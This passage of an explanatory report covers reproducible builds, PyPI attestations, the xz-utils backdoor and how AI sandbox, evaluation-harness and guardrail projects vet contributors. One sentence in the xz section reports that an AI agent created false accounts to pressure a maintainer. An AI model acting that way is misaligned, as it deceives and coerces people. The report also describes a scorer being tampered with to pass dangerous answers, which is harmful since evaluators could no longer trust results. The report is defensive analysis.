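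In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild version 0.2.1 of the Python package tidesurf and got a different result from the published package. The build uses Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, but the package's source did not pin Cython to an exact version. The publisher's build had used Cython 3.2.3, while the researchers' build installed the newer 3.2.6, which generated different C files. As a result, the two packages had different contents and different hashes.

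A rebuilder who sees only the hashes can't distinguish this from an attack. They have to unpack both versions, find the files that differ and work out why. If they suspect Cython, they can rebuild with version 3.2.3. A match would clear the package, and any remaining difference would need another explanation. Solarin and colleagues tested suspected causes this way for 134 packages, using a coding agent for much of the work. Most of the causes were changed tool versions, files generated by the publisher's pipeline, or source code that the pipeline had altered before building. So although a match is strong evidence, a mismatch is usually only a reason to look further.

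### Debian's rebuilds since 2013

Debian's developers held their first meeting on reproducible builds at their 2013 conference. They designed the buildinfo file in 2014 and have run automated tests since 2015. In 2017 Debian's policy began recommending that packages build reproducibly. By May 2026 the project had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs, by Levsen's count, and had sent most of the fixes to the programs' original authors.

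For most of that time Debian tested packages by building each one twice, under deliberately different conditions, and checking that the results matched. These tests help find bugs, but they don't check the packages that users download. In late 2024 developers started reproduce.debian.net, which recreates the recorded build environment of each published package and tries to produce an identical copy. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across many systems, considers the difference essential in its May report. If an attacker controls Debian's build machines, only a comparison with the packages those machines produced can reveal it.

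On May 9, 2026, reproduce.debian.net could reproduce 97.2% of packages for ordinary PCs in forky, the next Debian release, and 98.3% of those that work on any processor. The PC packages that failed came from 512 source packages. For some rarer processors, the rate was about 91%. In the current stable release, trixie, 95.6% of the PC packages were reproducible, but only 82.7% of the security updates were. The security figure is based on a small number of packages, with failures in 15 source packages, but users are in more of a hurry to install security updates than other packages.

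The next day Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now blocks a new package from entering testing, the collection that becomes the next release, if reproduce.debian.net can't reproduce it. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. In *Re: bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) explained on the release team's behalf that maintainers can ask for exceptions. Packages that were already unreproducible can stay for now, so the rule doesn't guarantee that everything in forky will be reproducible.

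A single official rebuilding service would also be a tempting target. Debian had five or six rebuilding services when Levsen asked developers to set up more, and he asked whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him.

### Building from a small seed

If independent rebuilders all use the same compiler and it has Thompson's modification, they will all produce the same bad package and their hashes will agree. Diverse double-compiling can detect the modification. Bootstrappable builds avoid the problem by starting without a ready-made compiler.

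The first program is a seed small enough for a person to check by hand. It does little more than turn typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. Developers use it to build a slightly more capable tool from source code, then use that tool to build the next. After several steps they have a simple C compiler, which can build an old version of GCC, which can in turn build a modern one. An inspector can read the source at every stage.

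One example is GNU Guix, a package manager and operating system. In April 2023 its developers announced that its more than 22,000 packages were now built from a seed of 357 bytes. Guix still needed a prebuilt copy of Guile, the programming language it uses to direct builds, and everything ran on an existing Linux kernel and ordinary processors. Thompson had warned that an attacker could hide the same kind of modification in hardware microcode, where it would be almost impossible to find. A bootstrappable build doesn't remove that risk, but it leaves far less unreadable code that users have to trust.

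### Who signs a Python package

Debian builds its packages on its own machines and keeps records of the builds. PyPI, where Inspect and NeMo Guardrails are published, receives finished packages from maintainers and has no authoritative record of how they were built. Maintainers once signed packages with PGP keys, but PyPI has dropped support for those signatures and now relies on trusted publishing and attestations.

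Trusted publishing, which PyPI introduced in 2023, replaces the long-lived upload tokens that maintainers used to store and thieves could copy. A maintainer first tells PyPI which build pipeline may publish the project, such as a particular workflow (an automated script) in a GitHub repository. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token naming the repository and the workflow. PyPI checks this token against the maintainer's instructions and, if they match, issues a short-lived upload token, as PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) explains.

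The workflow can use the same identity to sign an attestation, which is a statement about the package file. It presents its identity to Sigstore, a public signing service, and receives a short-lived certificate. The certificate identifies the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag from which the workflow ran (Santos-Grueiro, 2026, *A Difference Without a Distinction*). The workflow then signs the attestation, and PyPI publishes it alongside the package file. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing with the standard GitHub workflow do all this by default.

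The workflow, rather than a maintainer, signs the attestation. GitHub vouches for the workflow's identity, and Sigstore issues the certificate. A user can check that the signature is valid, that it matches the file they downloaded, and that the repository and workflow are the ones they expected. The user must already know which repository to expect, because an impostor can build a package from their own repository and produce a valid attestation for it.

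An attestation also can't show that a release is safe if the workflow that built it was compromised. In 2024 an attacker hijacked the GitHub workflow of Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and put a cryptocurrency miner into its releases. Ultralytics was already using trusted publishing and attestations. According to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, they didn't prevent the attack, but investigators could use the records to audit what the attacker had done.

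Even an honest attestation can point to the wrong source. Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, found this with version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python testing tool. The attestation gave the commit that had started the release workflow, but the release came from a later commit that updated the version number. One rebuilding tool followed the attestation and produced version 1.5.1. The other followed the release tag and chose the right commit. (The first tool's developers have since fixed this.)

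### Adoption, and whether anyone checks

The share of files uploaded to PyPI through trusted publishing rose from about 10% in February 2024 to over 25% by October 2025. At the end of 2025, PyPI (2025) counted more than 50,000 projects that used it, and 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation.

Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. In 2026, Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest release of each package on PyPI and three other registries and found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Many of those packages are old or abandoned. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of PyPI packages with regular releases, 40% had at least one attested release. A typical PyPI project probably has no attestation, but one with regular releases has a reasonable chance of having one.

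Attestations protect users only if somebody looks at them. In *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, the Python developer Brett Cannon recommends keeping them in a project's lock file, which lists the exact packages it installs. If a package has always come with an attestation and a new release lacks one, the user can see the change, which may mean that an attacker uploaded the release with stolen credentials.

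A release with weaker provenance evidence than an earlier one may also mean that a maintainer published an urgent fix by hand. Santos-Grueiro tested an optional rule in pnpm, a tool for installing JavaScript packages, that refuses such releases. It blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages, 14 of them because of one genuine security fix. A stricter rule requiring an identical signing identity would have flagged 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases, in large part because certificates include the branch or tag, which can change with every version. Comparing only the repository and the workflow seems more practical, though it catches less.

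AI agents now install many packages, and they seem to be no more careful than people. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) gave coding assistants packages with different kinds of security evidence. When an attestation was available, the assistants checked it before installing in 4 of 192 trials. When they had an attestation, a signed release and two other kinds of evidence, they checked none of it in any of 192 trials. All the assistants that checked were running Anthropic's Sonnet, one of the three models tested, so other models may do better or worse. An operator who wants these checks should probably build them into the installation tool instead of relying on the agent to do them.

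### Rebuilding Python packages

Outsiders can also rebuild Python packages without waiting for maintainers. In July 2025 Google launched OSS Rebuild, which determines how to build existing packages, rebuilds them, and publishes its own signed provenance when the result matches the original (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). Oracle's Macaron can also generate build instructions for these rebuilds.

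Dietrich and White ran both tools on 10,449 releases of popular PyPI packages. They included only pure-Python packages, because compiled code is harder to reproduce and neither tool attempts it.

| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Releases rebuilt | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Rebuilds identical to the published package | 1,092 (15.4%) | 1,131 (19.1%) |
| Rebuilds whose Python source matched the published package | 5,960 | 5,541 |
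| Of those, equivalent after removing harmless differences | 3,588 (60.2%) | 4,374 (78.9%) |

The last row comes from a tool the researchers wrote to ignore differences that shouldn't affect how a package behaves, such as line endings or the version of a standard build tool named in the package's description. This makes the results much more useful, because an engineer who had to investigate four out of five packages would soon stop reading the alerts. But users must also trust the tool's rules, since an attacker could hide a malicious change in a difference that a rule wrongly ignores. The researchers reviewed the rules by hand but have no machine-checked proof that the rules are safe.

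Solarin and colleagues used a different method on a broader range of packages. For PyPI packages without attestations, they completed 49.1% of the rebuilds, and 64.6% of those matched the published package apart from harmless differences. They therefore verified about a third of the packages they tried, having already excluded packages with no link to a public repository. The verification rate was higher for packages with attestations, mostly because of how their maintainers worked. Even without using the attestations, the researchers verified these packages at a rate 39.9 percentage points higher, and using the attestations added only 3.6 points.

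These low rates aren't inherent to Python. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, found that 98.28% of the Python packages in nixpkgs were reproducible in April 2023, up from 27.64% in December 2017. Nixpkgs is a software collection that specifies every package's build environment in detail. It makes its own builds, so this result doesn't verify the files on PyPI, but it suggests that PyPI's rate could be much higher if maintainers pinned their build tools and recorded their environments. For a project like Inspect, that would be modest work compared with reviewing outside contributions.

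### What each check proves

A user who sees a green tick next to a package may easily read too much into it. These are the conclusions that the evidence supports:

| Check | What a pass proves | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse double-compiling | This compiler binary corresponds to this source code | The second compiler and the machines that ran the test |
| Matching independent rebuild | This source, built in this environment, gives this exact package | The rebuilders, and any compiler or tool they all used |
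| Bootstrappable build | The compilers came from readable source and a small seed | The seed, the hardware and any remaining ready-made programs |
| Provenance attestation | A workflow with this identity signed a statement about this exact file | GitHub or a similar host, Sigstore, and everyone able to change or run the workflow |
| Trusted publishing | PyPI accepted the upload from a pipeline that the project had authorized | PyPI, the host, and everyone able to change or run the pipeline |

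An attestation connects a package to a repository, and a rebuild tests whether that repository's code produces the package. If an attacker changes only the package, the rebuild should reveal the change even when the attestation is valid.

None of these checks shows that the source code is trustworthy. Wheeler points out that a compiler can correspond exactly to source code that contains a Trojan horse, and Levsen notes that insecure software remains insecure when built reproducibly. A matching rebuild would not have exposed the xz-utils backdoor, because people built the package from release files that already contained the malicious material. Suppose a contributor to an evaluation harness changes a scorer so that it passes certain dangerous answers, and a tired maintainer merges the change. Every rebuilder will get the same package, and the attestation will correctly identify the project's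 own repository. The checks do guarantee that the bad line is in the public source, where a later reviewer can find it.

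## The xz-utils backdoor, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a set of free programs and a library for compressing files. Most Linux systems include it, and many need it to unpack the source code of other software. In February and March 2024, one of its two maintainers, who used the name Jia Tan, published releases containing a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on many servers. The instructions that activated it were missing from the project's public repository, so nobody could have found them by reading the source there. Jia Tan had been working on the project for more than two years.

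### A helpful stranger and a tired maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the software unpaid and more or less alone. About ten people were active in the project's chat channel, according to *Wolves in the Repository*. The programmer Russ Cox compiled a detailed public chronology, *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), from the project's emails and commits.

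Tan's first patch, on October 29, 2021, added a small settings file for text editors. The second, a month later, fixed what looked like a problem with reproducible builds. Collin first merged one of Tan's patches in February 2022. All these early contributions still look harmless. The same account had also sent a change to another project, libarchive, that replaced a function with a less secure one, and a maintainer there had accepted it. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (*On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024) could not tell whether this change was related to the later attack.

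On April 22, 2022, someone called Jigar Kumar complained on the mailing list that one of Tan's patches still had not been accepted. Collin had accepted four of Tan's other patches by then. On May 19, someone called Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for being slow and said that he had too little time and energy for the project, and that Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role.

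The emails then became harsher. Kumar wrote that nothing would happen until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he hadn't lost interest, but that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. He added that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Kumar accused him of choking the project. Ens said he was sorry about Collin's health and suggested that he hand over either the C version or the Java version. On June 29 Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

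Cox thinks that somebody invented Kumar and Ens to push Collin into giving Tan more control, and that it worked. Kumar's and Ens's email addresses don't appear anywhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. It's less clear that the pressure worked, because Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Tan after one complaint from Kumar and one fairly polite question from Ens. He may already have been inclined to do so when the worst emails arrived.

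Collin also followed the usual advice for an exhausted maintainer, which is to find help, but Tan was the only person offering much of it. Lins and colleagues point out that a maintainer under less stress is less likely to hand security work to someone they can't fully trust. A pressure campaign like this once required a person to write all the emails. Przymus and Durieux warn in *Wolves in the Repository* that automation could make these attacks simpler, and in July 2026 an AI agent created its own false accounts to pressure a maintainer.

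### From helper to publisher

Tan gained rights gradually. In October 2022 Collin added the account to the project's GitHub organization, and in November he arranged for bug reports to go to both of them. By December 30 Tan was merging changes without him. Cox dates Tan's first release to March 2023. But according to Collin's review notes, published by Tukaani, the project that develops XZ Utils, Tan signed the Git tag for that version while Collin still made the files that users downloaded. Tan took over that job from the next version, 5.4.3.

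During 2023 Tan did most of the project's maintenance, including work on translations, automated tests and the build system. Busy maintainers are usually glad to hand over such dull work, and it gave Tan control of the parts of the project that the attack would later need.

Trust in Tan also spread to other projects. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Tan became the XZ Utils contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests important open-source programs by feeding them malformed data. In June a newcomer called Hans Jansen sent patches that let the library choose between versions of a function when a program starts, a feature the backdoor later relied on. In July Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn that feature off during its tests. An automated check identified Tan as a maintainer of XZ Utils and marked the request as ready to merge, and Google soon accepted it. A Google engineer later explained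 that developers decide which parts of their projects the service tests.

### Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1

A project's repository contains its source code and a record of every change. Linux distributions often build instead from a release archive (or tarball), a compressed file that a maintainer prepares for each version. GitHub generates one archive automatically from the repository, and maintainers can also upload their own.

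The archive and the repository differ for ordinary reasons. XZ Utils uses Autotools, a set of programs that generates long build scripts for many kinds of computer. Maintainers usually put the finished scripts in the archive so that other people can build the software without installing Autotools. They leave the scripts out of the repository because they can regenerate them. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (2025), Kekäläinen, a Debian Developer, compared the archive and the repository for a later version without the backdoor. Four of the files found only in the archive came to more than 60,000 lines.

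Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the release archive. On February 23, 2024, Tan added the harmful program to the repository, disguised as compressed test files. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files for its tests, and according to a note that had been in that folder for years, many of them were made by hand and so had no readable source. The next day Tan released version 5.6.0. Its archive included an altered build script, absent from the repository, that extracted the hidden program and built it into the library.

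The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use the xz library, but Debian, Fedora and some other Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to report to systemd, which starts and stops services. Systemd's library loaded the xz library. The backdoor then replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check login keys, so that anyone who held a certain secret key could run commands on the server without logging in.

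Debian added version 5.6.0 to unstable, its development collection, on February 26. Three days later a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading the xz library by default, which would apparently have defeated the attack. The systemd project accepted the change on March 5, though distributions still had to adopt it. Meanwhile the new xz release was causing errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Tan published a fake fix on March 8, replaced the hidden files the next day, and released version 5.6.1. On March 25 Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to adopt the new version, and other accounts with no history supported the request. Debian adopted it two days later.

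### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed over several weeks that remote logins on Debian's development version were using a lot of processor time. A failed login that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8, and he had also seen Valgrind errors. Freund traced the delay to the xz library and at first thought somebody had tampered with Debian's package, but then he found the malicious material in the xz project's own archives and repository.

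He warned Debian and a private list of distributors on March 28, and the public the next day. In his message, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that he was not a security researcher and had left much of the code unanalyzed. The backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including Debian's testing distribution and the Fedora 40 beta. Kekäläinen, who has worked on several investigations of security breaches, thinks the backdoor would probably have stayed hidden for months or years without that half-second delay.

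### What is known about the attacker

Collin confirmed on his page about the incident that whoever held Tan's signing key made the two backdoored archives. He added that Tan never had access to the project's main website. Someone could in theory have stolen Tan's account, but Freund thought this unlikely because Tan had spent weeks discussing the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Collin's later review found nothing malicious in the releases Tan had made before 5.6.0. The first commit that prepared for the backdoor dates from January 2024.

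Almost everything else about the attacker is inference. Jia Tan is presumably a pseudonym, and it could stand for one person or several. Kumar and Ens look like sock puppets. Jansen does too, because he returned in 2024, but Przymus and Durieux consider it unclear whether the 2023 patches were part of the plan. The Intercept (2024) asked Tan for comment and got no reply. In mid-April Fortune (2024) called the attack probably state-sponsored. Lins and colleagues speculated only about a sophisticated organization with stable funding. Two years of patience and several false identities fit a government agency well, but a criminal group or a very determined individual could have done the same.

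Some people looked for clues in the times recorded on Tan's commits. On the security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), the programmer Alejandro Colomar pointed to a few large commits with a different time zone from Tan's usual one, which he suspected marked the start of serious work on the attack. Two days later Colomar (2024) withdrew the idea because Collin had handled those commits, which explained the time zone. Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky, found that Tan committed the malicious files at hours that didn't match the account's earlier habits, and this observation has held up better. It might mean that someone else was using the account, or only that Tan was working late.

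Nobody knows what the attacker planned to do with the access. *XZ Utils Backdoor*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, notes that no one has seen the attacker send any commands through the backdoor.

### Testing the earlier defenses

Collin appears to have promoted Tan without the kind of identity check that Debian requires. Lins and colleagues suggest a similar check for anyone about to become a maintainer, perhaps using the European Union's digital identity system. This would have stopped an attacker who was afraid to show documents, but not a government, which can issue its own. They add that attackers can steal identities, or bribe or threaten the real owners. A check at promotion would also have missed Kumar and Ens, who never asked for any rights. Signatures did not help because the malicious archives carried Tan's genuine signature.

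Code review is a harder case because Collin did a lot of it. His notes record a memory leak he fixed, a change he disliked and reverted, and additions he thought useless but accepted because Tan kept insisting. This kind of review would not have revealed what the test files contained. Tan committed them directly, without a pull request, but even if a rule had required a second person's approval, Collin would have seen only more unreadable files in a folder already full of them. Kekäläinen thinks another XZ developer might have grown suspicious because Tan added test data without a test to go with it. That clue was weak, though, because the project's existing test script automatically tries every new file in the folder, according to Tukaani's review notes.

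Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate test files and run them when needed, instead of accepting finished files. This stricter rule might have stopped the attack. When Tan replaced the hidden files in March, the commit message claimed that Tan had regenerated them in a way that would be easier to repeat. Tan would have struggled to answer a reviewer who asked for the generator. The rule would also be useful for evaluation harnesses, whose test data may also be too large or obscure to read.

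Review also failed on a change that anybody could read. In late February, Tan added a stray full stop to a build file, which made a test for Landlock fail. Landlock is a Linux sandbox that limits what a program can reach, so copies of xz built with that file would have run without this protection. Collin is listed in the commit as the person who added the change to the repository, and he found no sign that Tan had forged names on commits, so he probably missed the full stop.

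Rebuilding xz from Tan's archive alone would only have reproduced the backdoor. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) instead built xz from two sources on NixOS, a distribution he helps to develop. He used Tan's archive for one build and GitHub's automatic copy of the repository for the other, then compared the finished libraries. Generated scripts and documentation don't affect this comparison unless they change the libraries.

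With the backdoored version, the library built from Tan's archive was identical to the one built from the repository. The backdoor activated only when it detected the kind of build that Debian or Fedora uses, and NixOS does not build packages that way. When Malka imitated one of the conditions the backdoor checked for, the library from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210.

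Debian or Fedora would therefore probably have caught the backdoor if they had run this comparison in their normal build environment. The method also requires a package that builds reproducibly, as xz did in all 17 versions of the NixOS collection that Malka sampled from 2017 to 2023. And it assumes that the suspect copy of xz can't interfere with the second build. Such interference would be a weaker form of Thompson's compiler problem.

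Comparing archives directly with their repositories is simpler but produces many false alarms, because legitimate archives differ too. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, a 2025 blog post prompted by the xz case, describes auditing these differences across a whole distribution as hard and boring, and argues that the time would be better spent on the source code. PostgreSQL has made its archives reproducible, so anyone can regenerate one and check it. In late 2023, Collin noticed wrong file permissions in Tan's archive for version 5.4.5, and Tan wouldn't admit to a simple mistake. Collin made his own archive and compared the two, found nothing else wrong and let the release go ahead. The same comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the altered script.

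A distribution that built only from the repository would have received the hidden program without the script that activated it, so the attack as Tan carried it out would have failed there. Debian's developers disagreed about how much this proves. In Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), one developer argued that if Debian had built from repositories, Tan would have put the script there too. Another replied that more developers now build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed. A packager who routinely compares tarballs with repositories had already written to Debian's mailing list that people are used to challenging odd commits, and that automatic comparison might have spared Debian. Another subscriber pointed out that the hidden program itself had been in a commit.

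Tan's choice to keep the script out of the repository is some evidence that it might have been noticed there. Tan had the right to change the repository and could have added the script, but took the trouble to keep it out, presumably for fear that someone would read it. However, in a comment on LWN's article *A backdoor in xz*, mdeslaur (2024) doubted that anyone would have noticed the code in the repository, and thought the mismatch between the repository and the release had actually made it easier to find. The mismatch did help the investigation, but it had not alerted anyone before Freund started looking.

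Few packages would have had this protection in 2024. Lins and colleagues made a preliminary count of about 61 Debian packages that popular server software depends on, and found that only 10 came from archives that the hosting service generates automatically. The researchers could not trace the source of 9, and the rest came from archives that the projects had prepared separately.

### The approach to OpenJS, and what maintainers concluded

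Two weeks after Freund's message, two open-source foundations warned that other projects might be targets. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, described a series of similar emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many widely used JavaScript projects. The emails came under different names with overlapping addresses. Whoever wrote them urged the foundation to update a popular project to fix critical vulnerabilities, but gave no details, and wanted to become a maintainer despite having done little for the project. OpenJS refused. It saw a similar pattern at two JavaScript projects it doesn't host, and alerted their leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

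The alert called this a credible takeover attempt, but nobody has shown that the senders meant harm or had any connection with Tan. A pushy amateur might have written similar emails. OpenJS was also in a stronger position than Collin, because the emails went to a council rather than a single volunteer, and the council already had security policies to cite. Ginn and Arasaratnam advised maintainers to be wary of urgent requests, endorsements from unknown accounts and files that no one can read, and to notice when an exchange leaves them feeling inadequate.

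Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers to meet security standards, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams, in *In the wake of the xz utils hack*, reports that 88% had already heard of the attack. The company asked those maintainers how far they agreed with three statements:

| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Less trusting of pull requests from non-maintainers, or need to vet them more carefully | 66% |
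| Less trusting of co-maintainers' contributions, or need to vet them more carefully | 37% |
| The attack added to personal stress | 27% |

The first figure is about 58% of everyone surveyed. It may also exaggerate the loss of trust, because a maintainer who trusted people as much as before but had started to read their code more carefully could agree too. The gap between the first two figures is odd because Tan was a co-maintainer when the attack took place. People find it easier to suspect strangers than colleagues, and one respondent still trusted co-maintainers who had contributed for longer than Tan's whole campaign lasted.

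Their comments show how difficult the choice is. One maintainer no longer merges code they don't understand, and would ask the author to explain it line by line if necessary. Another wanted more vetting but couldn't risk scaring contributors away. A third had just added a new maintainer to a security-critical package using the same checks as before, and thought it wrong to punish everyone for one attacker.

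Collin's situation was common. The same survey found that 60% of maintainers were unpaid and 48% felt underappreciated (Tidelift, 2024). Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. The figure isn't proof that paying maintainers makes a project safer, because Tidelift's business depends on that claim and companies may prefer to pay maintainers who are already careful. Still, a paid maintainer probably has more time to compare a release archive with the source repository.

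### Did openness fail or work?

The case can be read as a failure of openness. Anyone could inspect XZ Utils, but many systems relied on one unpaid volunteer to decide who could publish it, and nobody else was checking the releases. Malka notes that people often trust open source because experts can audit it, and that Tan made this difficult by keeping part of the attack out of the repository.

Kekäläinen concludes nearly the opposite, that open-source software is the only kind people can trust. Freund could trace a slow login into another project's code and publish what he found, and within days people around the world had analyzed the backdoor. A customer who noticed the same delay in a closed product could only have asked the vendor about it. Lins and colleagues report that many experts who studied the case think similar attacks on closed software are possible, and that the security community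 has to assume some are already under way.

Both sides have a point, but about different stages. Public access to the code didn't reveal the backdoor for about five weeks, until Freund noticed a slowdown that a more careful attacker would have avoided. Once he was suspicious, that access helped enormously. The next attacker may not be as careless, so the stronger lesson is probably the danger of leaving a single tired maintainer in charge.

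### What changed afterwards

Arch Linux switched to building its xz package from the repository on the day Freund made his private report, and the Haiku operating system did the same two days later. Debian withdrew version 5.6.1 and rebuilt its build machines in case the backdoor had affected them. Malka proposed that NixOS adopt his comparison as a permanent safeguard for xz and, if it proved acceptable, extend it to other packages that its developers need early in the build.

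Collin removed the backdoor and the startup feature it had used, moved the project's website back to a server he controls, and published clean releases on May 29, 2024. A long-standing contributor from the Gentoo distribution became the second maintainer. Collin also promised an article about how the backdoor got in and what people could learn from it, but his page still listed it as unfinished in August 2026.

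Debian changed more slowly. In October 2025, according to Kekäläinen, it still had no system for verifying that its source archives came from the original projects. It kept the packaging files for 93% of its source packages in repositories on its own server, but didn't require this, and developers could upload a version that differed from the repository. Debian was still building xz from a maintainer's archive, now signed by Collin. The rule on reproducible packages that Debian introduced in 2026 doesn't check where source archives came from, only whether a package matches the source Debian already has.

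Whether funders did anything new is less clear. Ginn and Arasaratnam praised Alpha-Omega, which Microsoft, Google and Amazon fund, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, but both programs were already running. They also asked other governments to follow Germany's example. Collin opened an account for donations in January 2025, but a Finnish law on collecting money prevents him from accepting any from people in Finland.

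## How sandboxes, harnesses and guardrail libraries admit outside code

Lasse Collin had hardly anyone to consult when he made Jia Tan a maintainer. But open AI safety tools often have a company or an institute behind them, and their maintainers have written at least some rules for outside contributors. This section compares six projects. The sandboxes are gVisor and Firecracker. Firecracker runs programs for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in very small virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own kernel). The harnesses are Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI. The guardrail libraries are NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, from the company of the same name.

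### The published rules

gVisor has the most detailed rules. Under the governance document that gVisor had in late November 2026, anyone can propose a change, but it has to pass the tests and a maintainer has to approve it. The document leaves open whether a maintainer's own change needs a second maintainer. In practice it probably does, because GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. Maintainers decide on merges and releases by "lazy consensus", which means that work goes ahead unless somebody objects.

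To become a gVisor maintainer, a contributor must participate for at least six months, making substantial changes and reviewing other people's. An existing maintainer must then nominate them in public, and the maintainers vote. Maintainers who have been inactive for 12 months lose their merge rights unless they have declared a break. This leaves fewer forgotten accounts for an attacker to take over.

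Firecracker is stricter about each change. Its guide, as of June 2024, calls for two approvals, at least one from a maintainer, before a maintainer merges the change. Contributors normally choose their own two reviewers, but a maintainer chooses them for newcomers. This makes it harder for a newcomer to use a sock puppet's approval, although the guide doesn't specify who besides a maintainer can give the second approval.

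In April 2026, the *Contributing Guidelines* for NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails required contributors to open an issue, which is a public description of the problem or proposal, before sending a matching pull request. At least one maintainer then reviews the code. Guardrails AI's guide from the same month mentioned code review but not how many people had to approve a change. The June 2026 guide for the LM Evaluation Harness has no rule on approvals. In June 2026, the front page of *inspect_ai*, the UK AI Security Institute's repository for Inspect, linked to a separate contributing guide and covered only how to set up, test and document the code.

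Most of these projects publish little about who can make a release. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026), the package page for a version released in May, lists the organization as author but not the people with publishing rights. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page in an index of open-source projects, listed two PyPI maintainers and an automated publishing workflow for Inspect as of about September 2025.

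gVisor's is the only one of the five guides with a rule on AI-written code. Contributors may use any AI tool, according to gVisor's *Contributing* in December 2026, but they must thoroughly review what it produces before submitting it, and they answer for the result as its sole author.

In the table, "not stated" means only that the dated document has no rule on the point. A date inside a cell replaces the one in the first column.

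| Project and date | Who may merge | Approvals | Legal sign-off or signed commits | Who publishes releases | Rule on AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gVisor, Nov. 2026 | Maintainers | One, from a maintainer | Sign-off with real name (Dec. 2026) | Maintainers, by lazy consensus | AI tools allowed; human review required (Dec. 2026) |
| Firecracker, June 2024 | Maintainers | Two, at least one from a maintainer | Sign-off | Not stated | Not stated |
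| LM Evaluation Harness, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | License agreement for first-time contributors | Not stated | Not stated |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute), front page, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Two PyPI maintainers and an automated workflow (about Sept. 2025) | Not stated |
| NeMo Guardrails, Apr. 2026 | Not stated | Review by at least one maintainer | Sign-off or GPG-signed commits | Not stated | Not stated |
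| Guardrails AI, Apr. 2026 | Not stated | Code review; number not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A gap in the table is not evidence that a project lacks that check. A project can set GitHub to block merges that lack a certain number of approvals and never mention this in its guide. Firecracker's guide is more than two years old, and few projects had rules on AI-written code in mid-2024.

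In April 2026, Ecosyste.ms listed a security policy, a public list of maintainers and a CODEOWNERS file for Firecracker. A CODEOWNERS file names the people responsible for each part of the code, so that GitHub can ask them to review changes to it. The project's settings determine whether those people must approve the changes. In September 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed a CODEOWNERS file for the LM Evaluation Harness, but no security policy or governance document.

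### Legal checks and security checks

At least four of the six projects ask contributors for a legal statement, which isn't a security check, though it's easy to mistake it for one. gVisor, Firecracker and NeMo Guardrails use the Developer Certificate of Origin, which kernel developers also accept when they sign off a patch. The LM Evaluation Harness uses a contributor license agreement, in which contributors agree to terms for the project's use of their code. A bot posts instructions for the agreement on a newcomer's first pull request.

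These statements protect a project if somebody later claims that it has no right to use the code. They do not protect it against a backdoor, because someone who writes malicious code owns it like any other author and can truthfully certify that they have the right to submit it.

gVisor does require a real name in the sign-off, and an email address that matches the author of the change. But its guide describes no way of checking the name, and the University of Minnesota researchers had no trouble sending kernel patches under invented ones.

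NeMo Guardrails is more confusing because it accepts a cryptographic signature in place of the typed line. The contributor creates a GPG key, registers it with their GitHub account and signs each commit. GitHub can then confirm that the signature matches a key on that account. Debian developers also use GPG keys, but existing developers have met each key's owner or at least seen identity documents. NVIDIA's instructions include no such step, so a stranger can complete them in a few minutes under any name.

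The signature could help reveal a thief who used a known contributor's account without having the key. If the contributor always signed, reviewers might notice the unsigned commit. But the thief could probably add a new key to the account, or type the sign-off line, which NVIDIA also accepts. The project presents the signature mainly as a convenient way to agree to the certificate, and users have little reason to read more into it.

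The actual security checks are review and restrictions on the code itself. gVisor's restrictions are unusually specific. Its core may use only the standard library of Go (the language most of gVisor is written in), four named outside packages and some automatically generated code. The program that users run may use two more packages. A contributor therefore can't quietly add a dependency with a malicious author, because the new package would need an exception to a written rule.

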